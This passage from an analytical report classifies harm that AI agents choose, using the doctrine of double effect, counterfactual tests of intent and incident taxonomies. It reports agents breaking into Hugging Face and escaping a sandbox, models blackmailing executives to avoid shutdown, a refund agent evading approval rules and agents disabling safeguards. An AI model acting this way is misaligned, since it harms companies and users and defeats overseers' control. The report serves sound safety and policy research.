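The customers lose the same service in each case. All four also count as goal-directed AI harm if the developer didn't want the outage. But they differ in whether the agent intended the outage, and in what would have prevented it. (An agent that does harm as an end is probably following someone's orders, which makes it a case of misuse. Means and side effects are harder to classify.)

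### Double effect and closeness

Moral philosophers usually discuss means and side effects under the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The standard example compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby.

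The doctrine of double effect excuses a foreseen but unintended harm only if the good is in proportion to it. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying the aim was only to relieve pain. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who cause such harm must also accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. An agent that takes down a company's server to finish a test exercise would fail the proportionality condition even if the outage were only a side effect.

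A harder problem, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, is how finely to describe what someone intends. The terror bomber could claim to need the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders, which would make their actual deaths a side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, writes that describing intended means this narrowly makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive". Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

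The same argument applies to a data breach. An agent that copies a company's customer records needs the records, but it has no use for the company's loss of confidentiality. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed revising the doctrine to ask whether an agent deliberately involves the victims in its plan in order to benefit from their involvement, even if the harm itself is no use to it. An agent that steals records does involve the company in this way. Quinn's version seems better suited to classifying incidents because it doesn't require deciding whether taking a company's secrets and breaching its confidentiality are the same thing.

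### A test for what an agent intends

According to research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An investigator angry with an AI company could easily do the same, so a test of intention that doesn't depend on approval would help. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) develops such a test, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines it for AI systems.

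On this view, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason to prefer the act once that outcome was certain to happen anyway. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

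Suppose an AI agent scores 1 for solving a task and 0 for failing. It succeeds with probability 0.1 if it stays within its permissions and 0.6 if it breaks into a server for some data. The break-in also causes an outage. To find out whether the agent intends an outcome, we suppose that the outcome will happen whichever option the agent picks, and then compare the options again.

| What is certain to happen | Expected score for staying in bounds | Expected score for breaking in | Does the agent still have a reason to break in? |
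|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| The agent gets the data | 0.6 | 0.6 | No, so it intends to get the data |
| The server goes down | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes, so it only foresees the outage |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | No, but the data alone was enough |

This assumes that the data are equally useful however the agent gets them. In the last row, making both outcomes certain removes the reason to break in, so the agent might seem to intend both. Halpern therefore adds a condition that counts only the smallest set of outcomes that removes the reason, which excludes the outage. The test has to consider sets because an agent can have several reasons. In one of Halpern's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people and would do it for either death alone. He would still plant it if one death were certain anyway, so the test has to make both certain to remove his reason.

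*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives a simpler test for telling means from side effects. An effect counts as a means if the agent could not reach its goal without the things involved in that effect. This works for Alice's car, but it seems to give the wrong answer for the outage. The outage involves the server, and without the server there are no data to take, so the outage would count as a means. The counterfactual test avoids this problem because it changes only the outcome and leaves the server in place.

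The counterfactual test still depends on the investigator's choices, including which alternative to compare the act with. If we compare the break-in with a second break-in that would have obtained the same data, getting the data no longer explains the agent's choice, so the test won't count getting the data as intended. Halpern suggests comparing an act with doing nothing or with what others expected. For an AI agent, the natural comparison is staying within its permissions.

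The modeler must also choose how many separate outcomes to include, which brings back the problem of closeness. Halpern considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends the man's death if the model treats the collision and the death as one outcome, but only the collision if it treats them as two. Likewise, a company's loss of confidentiality counts as intended only if the model treats it and the agent's getting the data as one outcome. A standards committee that wanted to use the test would need a rule for this choice, such as treating a harm as part of the means when the means can't occur without it.

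### Trying the test on real systems

To use the table, we have to know what the agent wants, and with real AI systems we usually don't. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test that is based only on behaviour. Researchers make an outcome certain and check whether the system then acts differently. If it does, that is evidence that the system intended the outcome.

The test was tried informally on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended aspirin. Under the test, this change in advice means the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

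The test worked less well in another trial, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

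The same problem could arise with an agent that breaks into servers. If researchers give it the data and it stops, it may have wanted only the data, or it may have inferred that someone was watching. This test would change what the agent had left to gain, whereas Anthropic's resampling experiments changed what a model had reason to believe about its target. A careful investigator would want to do both. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer, the obvious experiment would be to tell them how the scorer worked.

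### Why penalties work better on side effects

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups of researchers tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects, often by using an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's score when it changes its surroundings too much. The penalty requires a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and a way to measure departures from it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that a poor choice of baseline or measure can create bad incentives, such as an incentive to stop anyone else from making irreversible changes.

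*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a similar failure in a simulated world where some patterns stay still and others change at random. The side effect penalty made the agent destroy more of the changing patterns, because destroying new ones brought the world closer to its original state. Destruction had been a side effect, but it became a means of lowering the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warned developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty", and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, considered important problems with such penalties still open.

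Even a perfect impact penalty might do little to prevent harm that an agent uses as a means to its goal. Copying a file barely changes the server it came from, so a measure of physical or digital disruption could miss a serious theft. Developers could penalise the theft directly, but they would need a much larger penalty.

To see why, suppose the agent in the worked example could also download the data slowly, which avoids the outage and reduces its chance of success only from 0.6 to 0.58. Any penalty above 0.02 for causing an outage will make it slow down. But to keep it from taking the data, the penalty for theft has to exceed 0.5, the whole advantage of breaking in. If the developer catches only one theft in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5. The agent also has much more to gain from hiding a theft than from hiding an outage, since it can avoid the outage with little loss in its chance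 of success.

Removing the reason for the theft may be easier. If the developer gives the agent a legitimate source of equally good data, breaking in no longer improves its score. Letting the agent give up without a penalty could also work, as it did for one of Anthropic's models. Neither measure would prevent an outage that the agent causes while doing permitted work.

Ward and colleagues show this difference in a causal diagram. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its score. They mention path-specific objectives, a training method that stops rewarding an agent for results it reaches along a chosen path. In the worked example, a developer could score the agent as if it had never had the stolen data, so breaking in would be worth 0.1, the same as staying in bounds. The outage never affected the score, so there is no path to remove,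 and a penalty for the outage would add one. Removing a path is difficult in practice because the developer has to know how the agent reached its answer and estimate how well it would have done otherwise.

### Blackmail as harm used as a means

The best-known experiments on AI agents that use harm as a means involve blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid being shut down (recounted in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one version, Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of a fictional company and discovers that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*, 2026).

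The threat is a means because the plan works only if the executive fears exposure. If the executive were going to leave the system running anyway, the threat would serve no purpose. But the plan doesn't require the affair to come out, and the model would lose its leverage if it did.

Blackmail, as researchers count it, is a narrower category than harm used as a means. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) instructs its automatic grader to count blackmail only if the model contacts the person directly and implies that the information will leak unless they comply. Telling the person's boss in order to get the person fired doesn't count. That may be a sensible definition of blackmail, but getting someone fired to prevent a shutdown is also harm used as a means, so a low blackmail rate doesn't rule out other harm used as a means.

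The original scenario was dramatic on purpose, to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", according to a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team quoted by Willison (2026). In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called the early scenarios contrived and built 35 less dramatic ones, set in seven industries. In each, an agent doing routine office work comes across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of access to data, and an opportunity to respond with misconduct such as deception, sabotage or coercion. They ran ten models 25 times on each scenario, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of runs with misconduct for four of the models.

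| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat removed | Opportunity removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Removing the threat is close to the counterfactual test, because the agent is then guaranteed what it would otherwise have had to protect. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had misbehaved only to protect itself or its goals, its rate of misconduct should have fallen almost to zero. It fell by less than half, so the model probably had other reasons, or no consistent ones. GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved slightly more without a threat, so its results don't support the idea that it was protecting anything. The usual description of these experiments, that an AI harms people to save itself, therefore fits only some of the misconduct.

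Zhang and colleagues also checked the models' written reasoning for four things: signs that the model recognised the threat, that it recognised the opportunity, and that it recognised taking the opportunity would be wrong, and a justification. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but met all four conditions in only 30%. So an agent can apparently use a harm as a means without showing that it recognises the harm as such.

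*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) covers only harm used as a means, in scenarios where a harmful act was the only way for a model to preserve its goal. The study paired 14 goals with 18 harms and asked one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to choose between preserving the goal and avoiding the harm. In separate questions, the model also ranked the goals by importance and the harms by severity. It was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was more severe. A simple sum of the two ratings, with severity counted as negative, explained over half of the variation in its choices. This is roughly what one would expect if the model weighs the harm against the goal, and it suggests that a penalty too small relative to the goal's importance won't prevent the harm.

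Their rates depended heavily on how the scenario was presented. In a simulated mailbox, the model did harm in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated that the harmful act was the only way to preserve its goal. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to infer this from open messages, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. The 2.8% rate offers limited reassurance, because 84% of those runs ended without the model either doing the harm or refusing. A more capable model might reach the choice much more often.

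Training can apparently reduce this behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with both a threat and an opportunity, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 7.0% of the time and its successor 0.2%. They attribute such improvements to better safety training, citing *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). According to The Next Web, Anthropic taught Claude both the rules and the reasons for behaving well. But in 2026 Lynch and colleagues found newer frontier models still sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

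### What "unintended" can cover

If a definition of an accident takes the agent's own intentions into account, a harm that was the agent's end or means is not "unintended", so the harm to the blackmailed executive is not an accident under that definition. A side effect the agent did not know about is unintended on any reasonable account.

Known side effects are less clear. Ward and colleagues' test identifies what lawyers call direct intent, which excludes side effects. But lawyers also recognize indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends. A person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers, although the payout doesn't depend on their deaths.

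For safety engineering, the direct sense is the better choice. Safety standards already cover some harm that people could see coming, such as pollution from a scheduled engine test. If "unintended" excluded every known side effect, an engineer who predicted the run-off and mentioned it in a memo would have turned a mishap into something else. So "unintended" should cover both kinds of side effect. (Whether a developer's own foresight changes the answer is a separate matter.)

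This still gives awkward results. In the worked example, the agent intended to take the data but didn't intend the outage. Under a standard that covers only "unintentional" damage, the outage would be a mishap, but the loss of confidentiality probably wouldn't be. The standard would then cover only part of the harm from the attack, and the part it excluded might be more serious.

Investigators can also disagree about whether a harm was deliberate or a side effect. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to set up an account with limited privileges, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes it easier to attack. The paper treats this as a deliberate harm because the agent changed the setting on purpose after misreading the request. By the counterfactual test, though, the harm looks like a side effect, because the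 agent would still have had its reason to change the setting if the machine were going to become less secure anyway.

### Do victims and engineers need to care?

One could object that the distinction between means and side effect has no practical importance, because the company's customers lose service whether the agent needed the outage or merely expected it. Some philosophers go further and deny that the difference between intended and foreseen harm ever matters morally. An engineer might add that a sealed-off test environment would have prevented all four versions of the outage.

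The objection is mostly right about victims. A company with a broken server needs the same repairs and has much the same claim to compensation whatever the agent's goal was. But the company still has a practical reason to find out what that goal was. If the agent wanted the company's data, it may try again once the server is restored. If it overloaded the server while pursuing something else, adding capacity might solve the problem.

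The distinction matters to engineers because it affects how an agent responds when a safeguard works. If an agent needs an outage and a safeguard prevents it, the agent will look for another way to cause one. An agent that would cause an outage only as a side effect won't, because it has no use for one. Past failure rates are therefore a better guide to side effects than to harm that the agent uses as a means. Harm of that kind calls for security methods or for removing whatever makes it worthwhile to the agent.

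Greater capability also affects side effects and harmful means differently. A more capable agent should be better at avoiding side effects when its developer penalises them, since it can predict them and find alternatives that serve its goal nearly as well. It should also be better at theft and blackmail, if these still serve its goal.

However, whether a type of harm is a means or a side effect can change with the circumstances. Suppose the company limits download speeds from its server to prevent further outages. An agent that can finish its task at the slower speed has no reason to bypass the limit. But if the limit makes the task impossible, bypassing it becomes a means to the agent's goal, and the agent may work hard to disable the safeguard even though it never wanted an outage.

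## How do risk and incident classifications record harm that an AI system chose?

People who record AI incidents have to settle the question of intent sooner than philosophers do, because they must put each event in a category. Their choice affects which events researchers count together, what a company has to report, and who looks for a remedy. Nearly every scheme has an obvious place for the fraudster's text generator and for the false touchdown signal on the Mars lander. The agent that split a $90 refund to get round an approval rule is harder to place. Depending on the scheme, it could count as an accident, a malfunction, misalignment or a lack of robustness.

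### Accident as the alternative to misuse

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) write that risks from AI were usually divided at the time into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accidents are harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. An agent that breaks into a company to do better on a test also behaves in a way its developer didn't intend, so the break-in would count as an accident even if the agent understood its surroundings perfectly well.

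Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that two categories were too few, because both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and on a single person or system that could have behaved differently. They added a structural perspective for cases where changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They suggested that, for an avalanche, asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

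Structural causes can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. When a self-driving Uber killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

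According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had also disabled the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks before the Hugging Face break-in, because it wanted to measure their hacking ability accurately. A structural account of the break-in would cover decisions like that one and the pressures behind them, but it would do less to distinguish a car that didn't brake from an agent that went looking for stolen credentials.

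*Proposal*, an online forum post, argues that people who worry about AI systems acting against human wishes should call this an accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident. One reason is that outsiders otherwise assume the worry is about misuse. A better reason is that society does not accept a manufacturer's good intentions, or one expert's brilliant safety plan, as sufficient protection from heavy machinery. The author also hopes the word will discourage people from projecting human desires onto a machine.

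One reader of the post worried that "accident" implies a safe default from which something went wrong, when unsafe behaviour may itself be the default. Another linked to an essay that rejects the split between accident and misuse altogether. A third thought "war" was closer, because such a system is frightening for its agency, but accepted that an accident might be involved in creating it. That last point seems right, and it suggests that people may be using "accident" for two different events. A developer can accidentally produce an agent with the wrong aims, and the agent can then do harm on purpose.

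The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control over an AI system under malfunctions. "Malfunction" arguably fits an agent like the refund-splitter less well than "accident" does, since the agent may be doing just what its training rewarded. But the label is adequate for a reader who only needs to know whether a person meant the harm.

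### Whose wishes came true

Another approach is to ask who wanted the outcome. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes the three usual categories this way. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators didn't. In an accident, the people in power didn't want it, but it happened through error.

This gives goal-directed AI harm its own category, misalignment, but "wanted" could mean wanted as an end or as a means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to know how a scorer worked and had no use for the company's losses. If misalignment covered only harm that an AI system wants for its own sake, it would cover very little. If it also covers harm that the system uses as a means, it includes the break-in but not an outage that the agents merely expected.

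The misalignment and accident categories also overlap. OpenAI didn't want the break-in, and it happened partly because the company made errors in isolating its test machines. The definitions don't specify which category takes priority when an AI system pursues a goal and human error lets it succeed.

Grace herself objects that one outcome can satisfy several parties at once. In her example, Bob buys an AI system that plans business strategy because it will make his company thrive, though he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. Other owners do the same, and eventually the systems devote all the world's resources to keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This sounds like misalignment, because the strange values that prevail are the systems' own, but also like misuse, because Bob chose it knowingly. The legislators who left the choice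 to him may have done so by accident.

An AI system and a person can also share responsibility for harm on a small scale. Suppose the refund agent's manager notices that it closes complaints unusually fast, guesses that it is bypassing the approval rule, and decides not to check. The agent wants the complaints closed, and the manager likes the figures. Only the company's owners lose money. Someone filling in a form with one box for the cause would have to pick either the agent or the manager, and the record would omit the other's part in the harm.

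### What an AI system "knows"

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thinks about severe harm. They group risks by what would help to prevent them, which gives four areas:

- Misuse: a user directs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
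- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm that the developer didn't intend, without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.

The difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define unusually broadly. Behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. A reason counts if researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system can't put it into words. Extrinsic reasons lie in the system's surroundings.

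In their example of an extrinsic reason, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The joke is hurtful because of a fact the system didn't have, so it is a mistake. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the system had joked anyway because training had rewarded it for being funny, the reason would be intrinsic and the joke would be misaligned.

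The test gives a clear result for the Hugging Face agents, some of which wrote that the attack was out of scope. It is harder to apply to Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into a real company that it took for a willing participant. Nobody had told the model that the company wasn't taking part, but the model had the information that nobody had given it permission, and it went ahead. Whether this was misalignment depends on which of these two facts better explains the break-in. An investigator could try to find out by changing one fact at a time, as Anthropic did in its resampling experiments.

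Under this test, an AI system can be misaligned even if it sincerely believes it is doing nothing wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that trades shares. Training rewards it for making money and penalises it when someone catches it trading on inside information. It might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. They still call this misalignment, because the training produced the belief. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as simulated. If training had taught it to explain away inconvenient evidence, then by the same reasoning even a sincere error about whether those systems were real would have had an intrinsic cause.

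This definition of misalignment is broad enough to include many harms that an AI system doesn't pursue as a goal. Shah and colleagues' first example is a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often because some part of the model responds to the applicant's status. The model isn't working toward that harm, and it wouldn't try another way to cause it if someone blocked the first. A count of misalignment cases would therefore overstate how often AI systems pursue harm.

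The boundary between misalignment and mistakes can also be hard to find. Shah and colleagues classify as a mistake the case of an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and seriously suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. If a probe showed that the model had recognised the source as a joke and repeated the advice anyway, the reason would be intrinsic and the same advice would count as misalignment. Better tools for reading models could therefore change how old cases are classified.

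Shah and colleagues also classify side effects by whether the agent foresees them. If an agent foresees that its downloads will crash a server, the crash is misalignment, even if the agent has no use for it. If the agent designs a new chemical compound that turns out to be destructive in a way it couldn't have predicted, that is a mistake. A definition of "unintended" based on what an agent aims at would count both side effects as unintended. Shah and colleagues separate them because they want overseers to learn everything a system knows about its plan, which could reveal a side effect that the system foresees but not one that it doesn't.

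For mistakes, they think ordinary safety engineering is largely sufficient. They suggest more capable systems, gradual release, keeping AI out of decisions with extreme stakes, and "shields" that check each action before it takes effect. Against misalignment, they first try to train a system that doesn't pursue the wrong goals. In case that fails, they also treat the system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring. This groups goal-directed AI harm with misuse, as something that needs defences against an adversary. They also say that the four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the developer would then need defences against both misuse and misalignment.

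### Separate columns for cause and intent

A database can avoid some of these overlaps by recording several facts about each event instead of one label. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) did this for published descriptions of AI risk. The March 2026 version of this MIT database held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and the team had enough information to classify 1,480 of them (86%) by cause.

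The AI Risk Repository classifies the cause of each risk in three columns. Entity records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, intent records whether the outcome was expected, and timing records whether the risk occurred before or after deployment. Each column also has an "other" option for risks that are ambiguous or fall between the main choices. Coders choose exactly one value in each column, and any combination is allowed. They can therefore enter "AI" together with "intentional", which makes this one of the few schemes that can record harm an AI system chose.

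The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's public page, defines "intentional" as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and "unintentional" as an unexpected one. The definition of "intentional" doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. By this definition, an outage is intentional if an agent wanted it, needed it or merely foresaw it, and unintentional only if the agent didn't expect it. So the MIT scheme, like DeepMind's, puts known side effects in the same category as harm used as a means.

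Neither definition specifies who has to expect the outcome. When the entity is an AI system, the natural reading is that the system expected it, but a coder who takes "unintentional" to mean "not what the developer wanted" could easily enter the opposite value for the same event. With only one intent column, coders can't record that the system expected the harm and the developer didn't, which is what makes these cases unusual. Two columns would solve this, one for what the people responsible expected and one for what the AI system expected, each with "unknown" as an option.

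"Unknown" would be useful for a case like Mythos 5's attack through PyPI, where Anthropic revised its own account of what the model believed.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together, and that their scheme simplifies this. They put 21% of the coded risks under "other" because the cause was ambiguous or involved both. Bob's purchase and the manager's decision not to look would probably go there too.

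The scheme is now applied to events that have happened as well as to risks described in advance. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes the MIT taxonomy among its taxonomies. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share that were intentional has risen every year since 2021, and that the share attributed to humans rather than AI has also risen.

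Most of the extra intentional incidents are probably cases of misuse, but separate totals for entity and intent can't establish this. Suppose humans caused 60 of 100 incidents, AI systems caused the other 40, and 50 of the 100 were intentional. AI systems could then have intentionally caused anywhere from 0 to 40 incidents. To find out how common goal-directed AI harm is, a researcher has to count the incidents classified as both caused by AI and intentional.

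### What a coder can record about an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents and hazards without reference to intent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An event that "could plausibly lead to" harm is a hazard, whereas Leveson and Thomas's handbook uses "hazard" to mean a dangerous state of a system. Under the OECD's definitions, the Hugging Face break-in is clearly an incident. The case in which an agent took full control of its own machine to change the time on a practice post would be a hazard at most.

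Like the aviation definition, this one lets people record an event before anyone knows why it happened. But a database that recorded only that an event met the definition would mix break-ins by AI agents with crashes and deepfakes, so researchers add their own labels. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents and checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk to investors. They could do this for 1,901 incidents, where a company had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. In half of these, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after.

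Their codebook, the instructions for labelling each incident, uses the 24 risk types from MIT's other classification, which sorts risks by the kind of harm. It doesn't use the entity and intent columns. The closest match for goal-directed AI harm is type 7.1, which covers AI systems whose own goals conflict with what people want or value. Under the codebook, this type applies when a system acts against its operators' or users' intent "in pursuit of an objective".

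A coder assigns that label by applying a series of rules for borderline cases. The first rule separates cases where a person deliberately used AI to do harm from cases where the system misbehaved on its own. Under this rule, a coder would probably have classified the Hugging Face attack as misuse until OpenAI disclosed its role, and as a failure of the AI system itself after that.

A later, less helpful rule assigns any wrong action to type 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. Its examples include a car, a robot and "an agent deleting files". An agent might delete files because it misread a folder name, or because the files recorded that it had broken a rule. No rule for borderline cases separates 7.1 from 7.3, so a coder could reasonably put the second case, like the refund-splitter, under either type.

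This choice can affect the study's results. Allmendinger and colleagues report that companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of "system failures", a group that includes 7.3 but not 7.1. If a coder files an agent's deliberate rule-breaking under 7.3, it counts as a system failure, as does the accident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray. If the coder files it under 7.1, it falls outside all three broad groups they compare.

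Other fields in the codebook record some of what 7.1 leaves out. One describes what the AI system did, and its option "Act" means that the system carried out a strategy toward a goal and updated the strategy along the way. That fits the agents well, but it would also fit a chess program. Another field records whether the harm came from misuse, but it lists only the deployer, a user or a third party as possible misusers. Because OpenAI was using its models for a hacking test, a coder following the rules would probably enter "within purpose" for the Hugging Face attack. That would describe OpenAI's use of the models accurately, but it could give a reader quite the wrong impression of what the models did.

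Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the coding. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 agreed with a human coder at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that the model can apply the rules much as a person would, but kappa doesn't measure whether the rules separate the categories correctly. Every label also needs a supporting quotation from the incident reports. If a company tells reporters that its agent had a "glitch", and they print nothing else about the cause, the reports may contain no quotation to support label 7.1.

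### "Accidental" and "unintended" in recent papers

The databases publish their rules, but papers on AI risk often use the same words with different meanings. Three papers already discussed would each describe the refund-splitter differently.

If the agent knew the rule, *The AI Risk Spectrum* would classify splitting the refund as misalignment. Sienicki and Sienicki would call it accidental even though the agent carried out its plan perfectly, but they stress that "accidental" doesn't mean random. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* would classify the refund as an "unintended behavior" but not a mistake. Its example of a mistake is an agent that means to save a file but clicks "Delete" because it has misjudged the button's position.

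Most of this disagreement disappears once it is clear whose knowledge or wishes each term refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies harm by what people and the AI system realised, Sienicki and Sienicki classify it by what people wanted, and *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* compares the agent's conduct with what its user wanted. Their classifications of the refund could differ without any disagreement about the facts.

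The remedies differ, however. If an agent clicks the wrong button, making it more accurate will solve the problem. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when a system is pursuing a badly specified objective, making it more reliable can make the harm worse. This is a good reason not to let "accidental" imply that something broke.

The categories can easily overlap, as in a case that *The AI Risk Spectrum* classes as an accident. While training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign in the reward function, the formula that scores the model's outputs. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

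The reversed sign was an accident by any definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Shah and colleagues for its account of accidents, but by their test the model's behaviour was misaligned, because a wrong reward function is one of their two kinds of intrinsic reason. Both labels are correct if "accident" describes what the researchers did and "misalignment" describes what the model then did. An incident report that allows only one label would omit either the cause or the behaviour.

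### What the law requires companies to report

Legislators have mostly defined reportable incidents by their results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to notify the state within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". According to KQED, the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. No one was hurt at Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

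One clause of the statute covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and it doesn't require an injury. The conduct must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the clause excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. The Hugging Face agents tried to fool a scorer during a test of hacking, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applied. But California officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

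The law's definition of catastrophic risk has a clever way of avoiding the question of machine intent. Among other things, it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A court wouldn't have to decide whether the model has a mind. It would still have to decide what the imaginary human was thinking, though, because taking something by honest mistake isn't theft. For an agent that believed it had permission, the difficulty would return. (A cyberattack without human oversight is on the same list and avoids this comparison, but the risk must still be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.)

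The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't depend on intent, and an "incident" doesn't have to involve a malfunction. It therefore covers harm that an AI system pursues while working exactly as trained, as long as the harm is one of those listed. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in, but that doesn't establish that it had to.

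Defining incidents by their results helps a reporting law for the same reason it helps in aviation, because a company can't escape its duty to report by claiming that its model meant no harm. The weakness is that a damage threshold can exclude serious warnings. An agent that breaks into a company's computers and does little damage has still shown that it is willing and able to break in, and its next target may be a hospital. A small sensor fault can also be a warning, but a sensor doesn't seek out more valuable targets. A legislature could address this, still without referring to intent, by requiring reports of any unauthorised access by an AI system to someone else's computers, whatever the damage.

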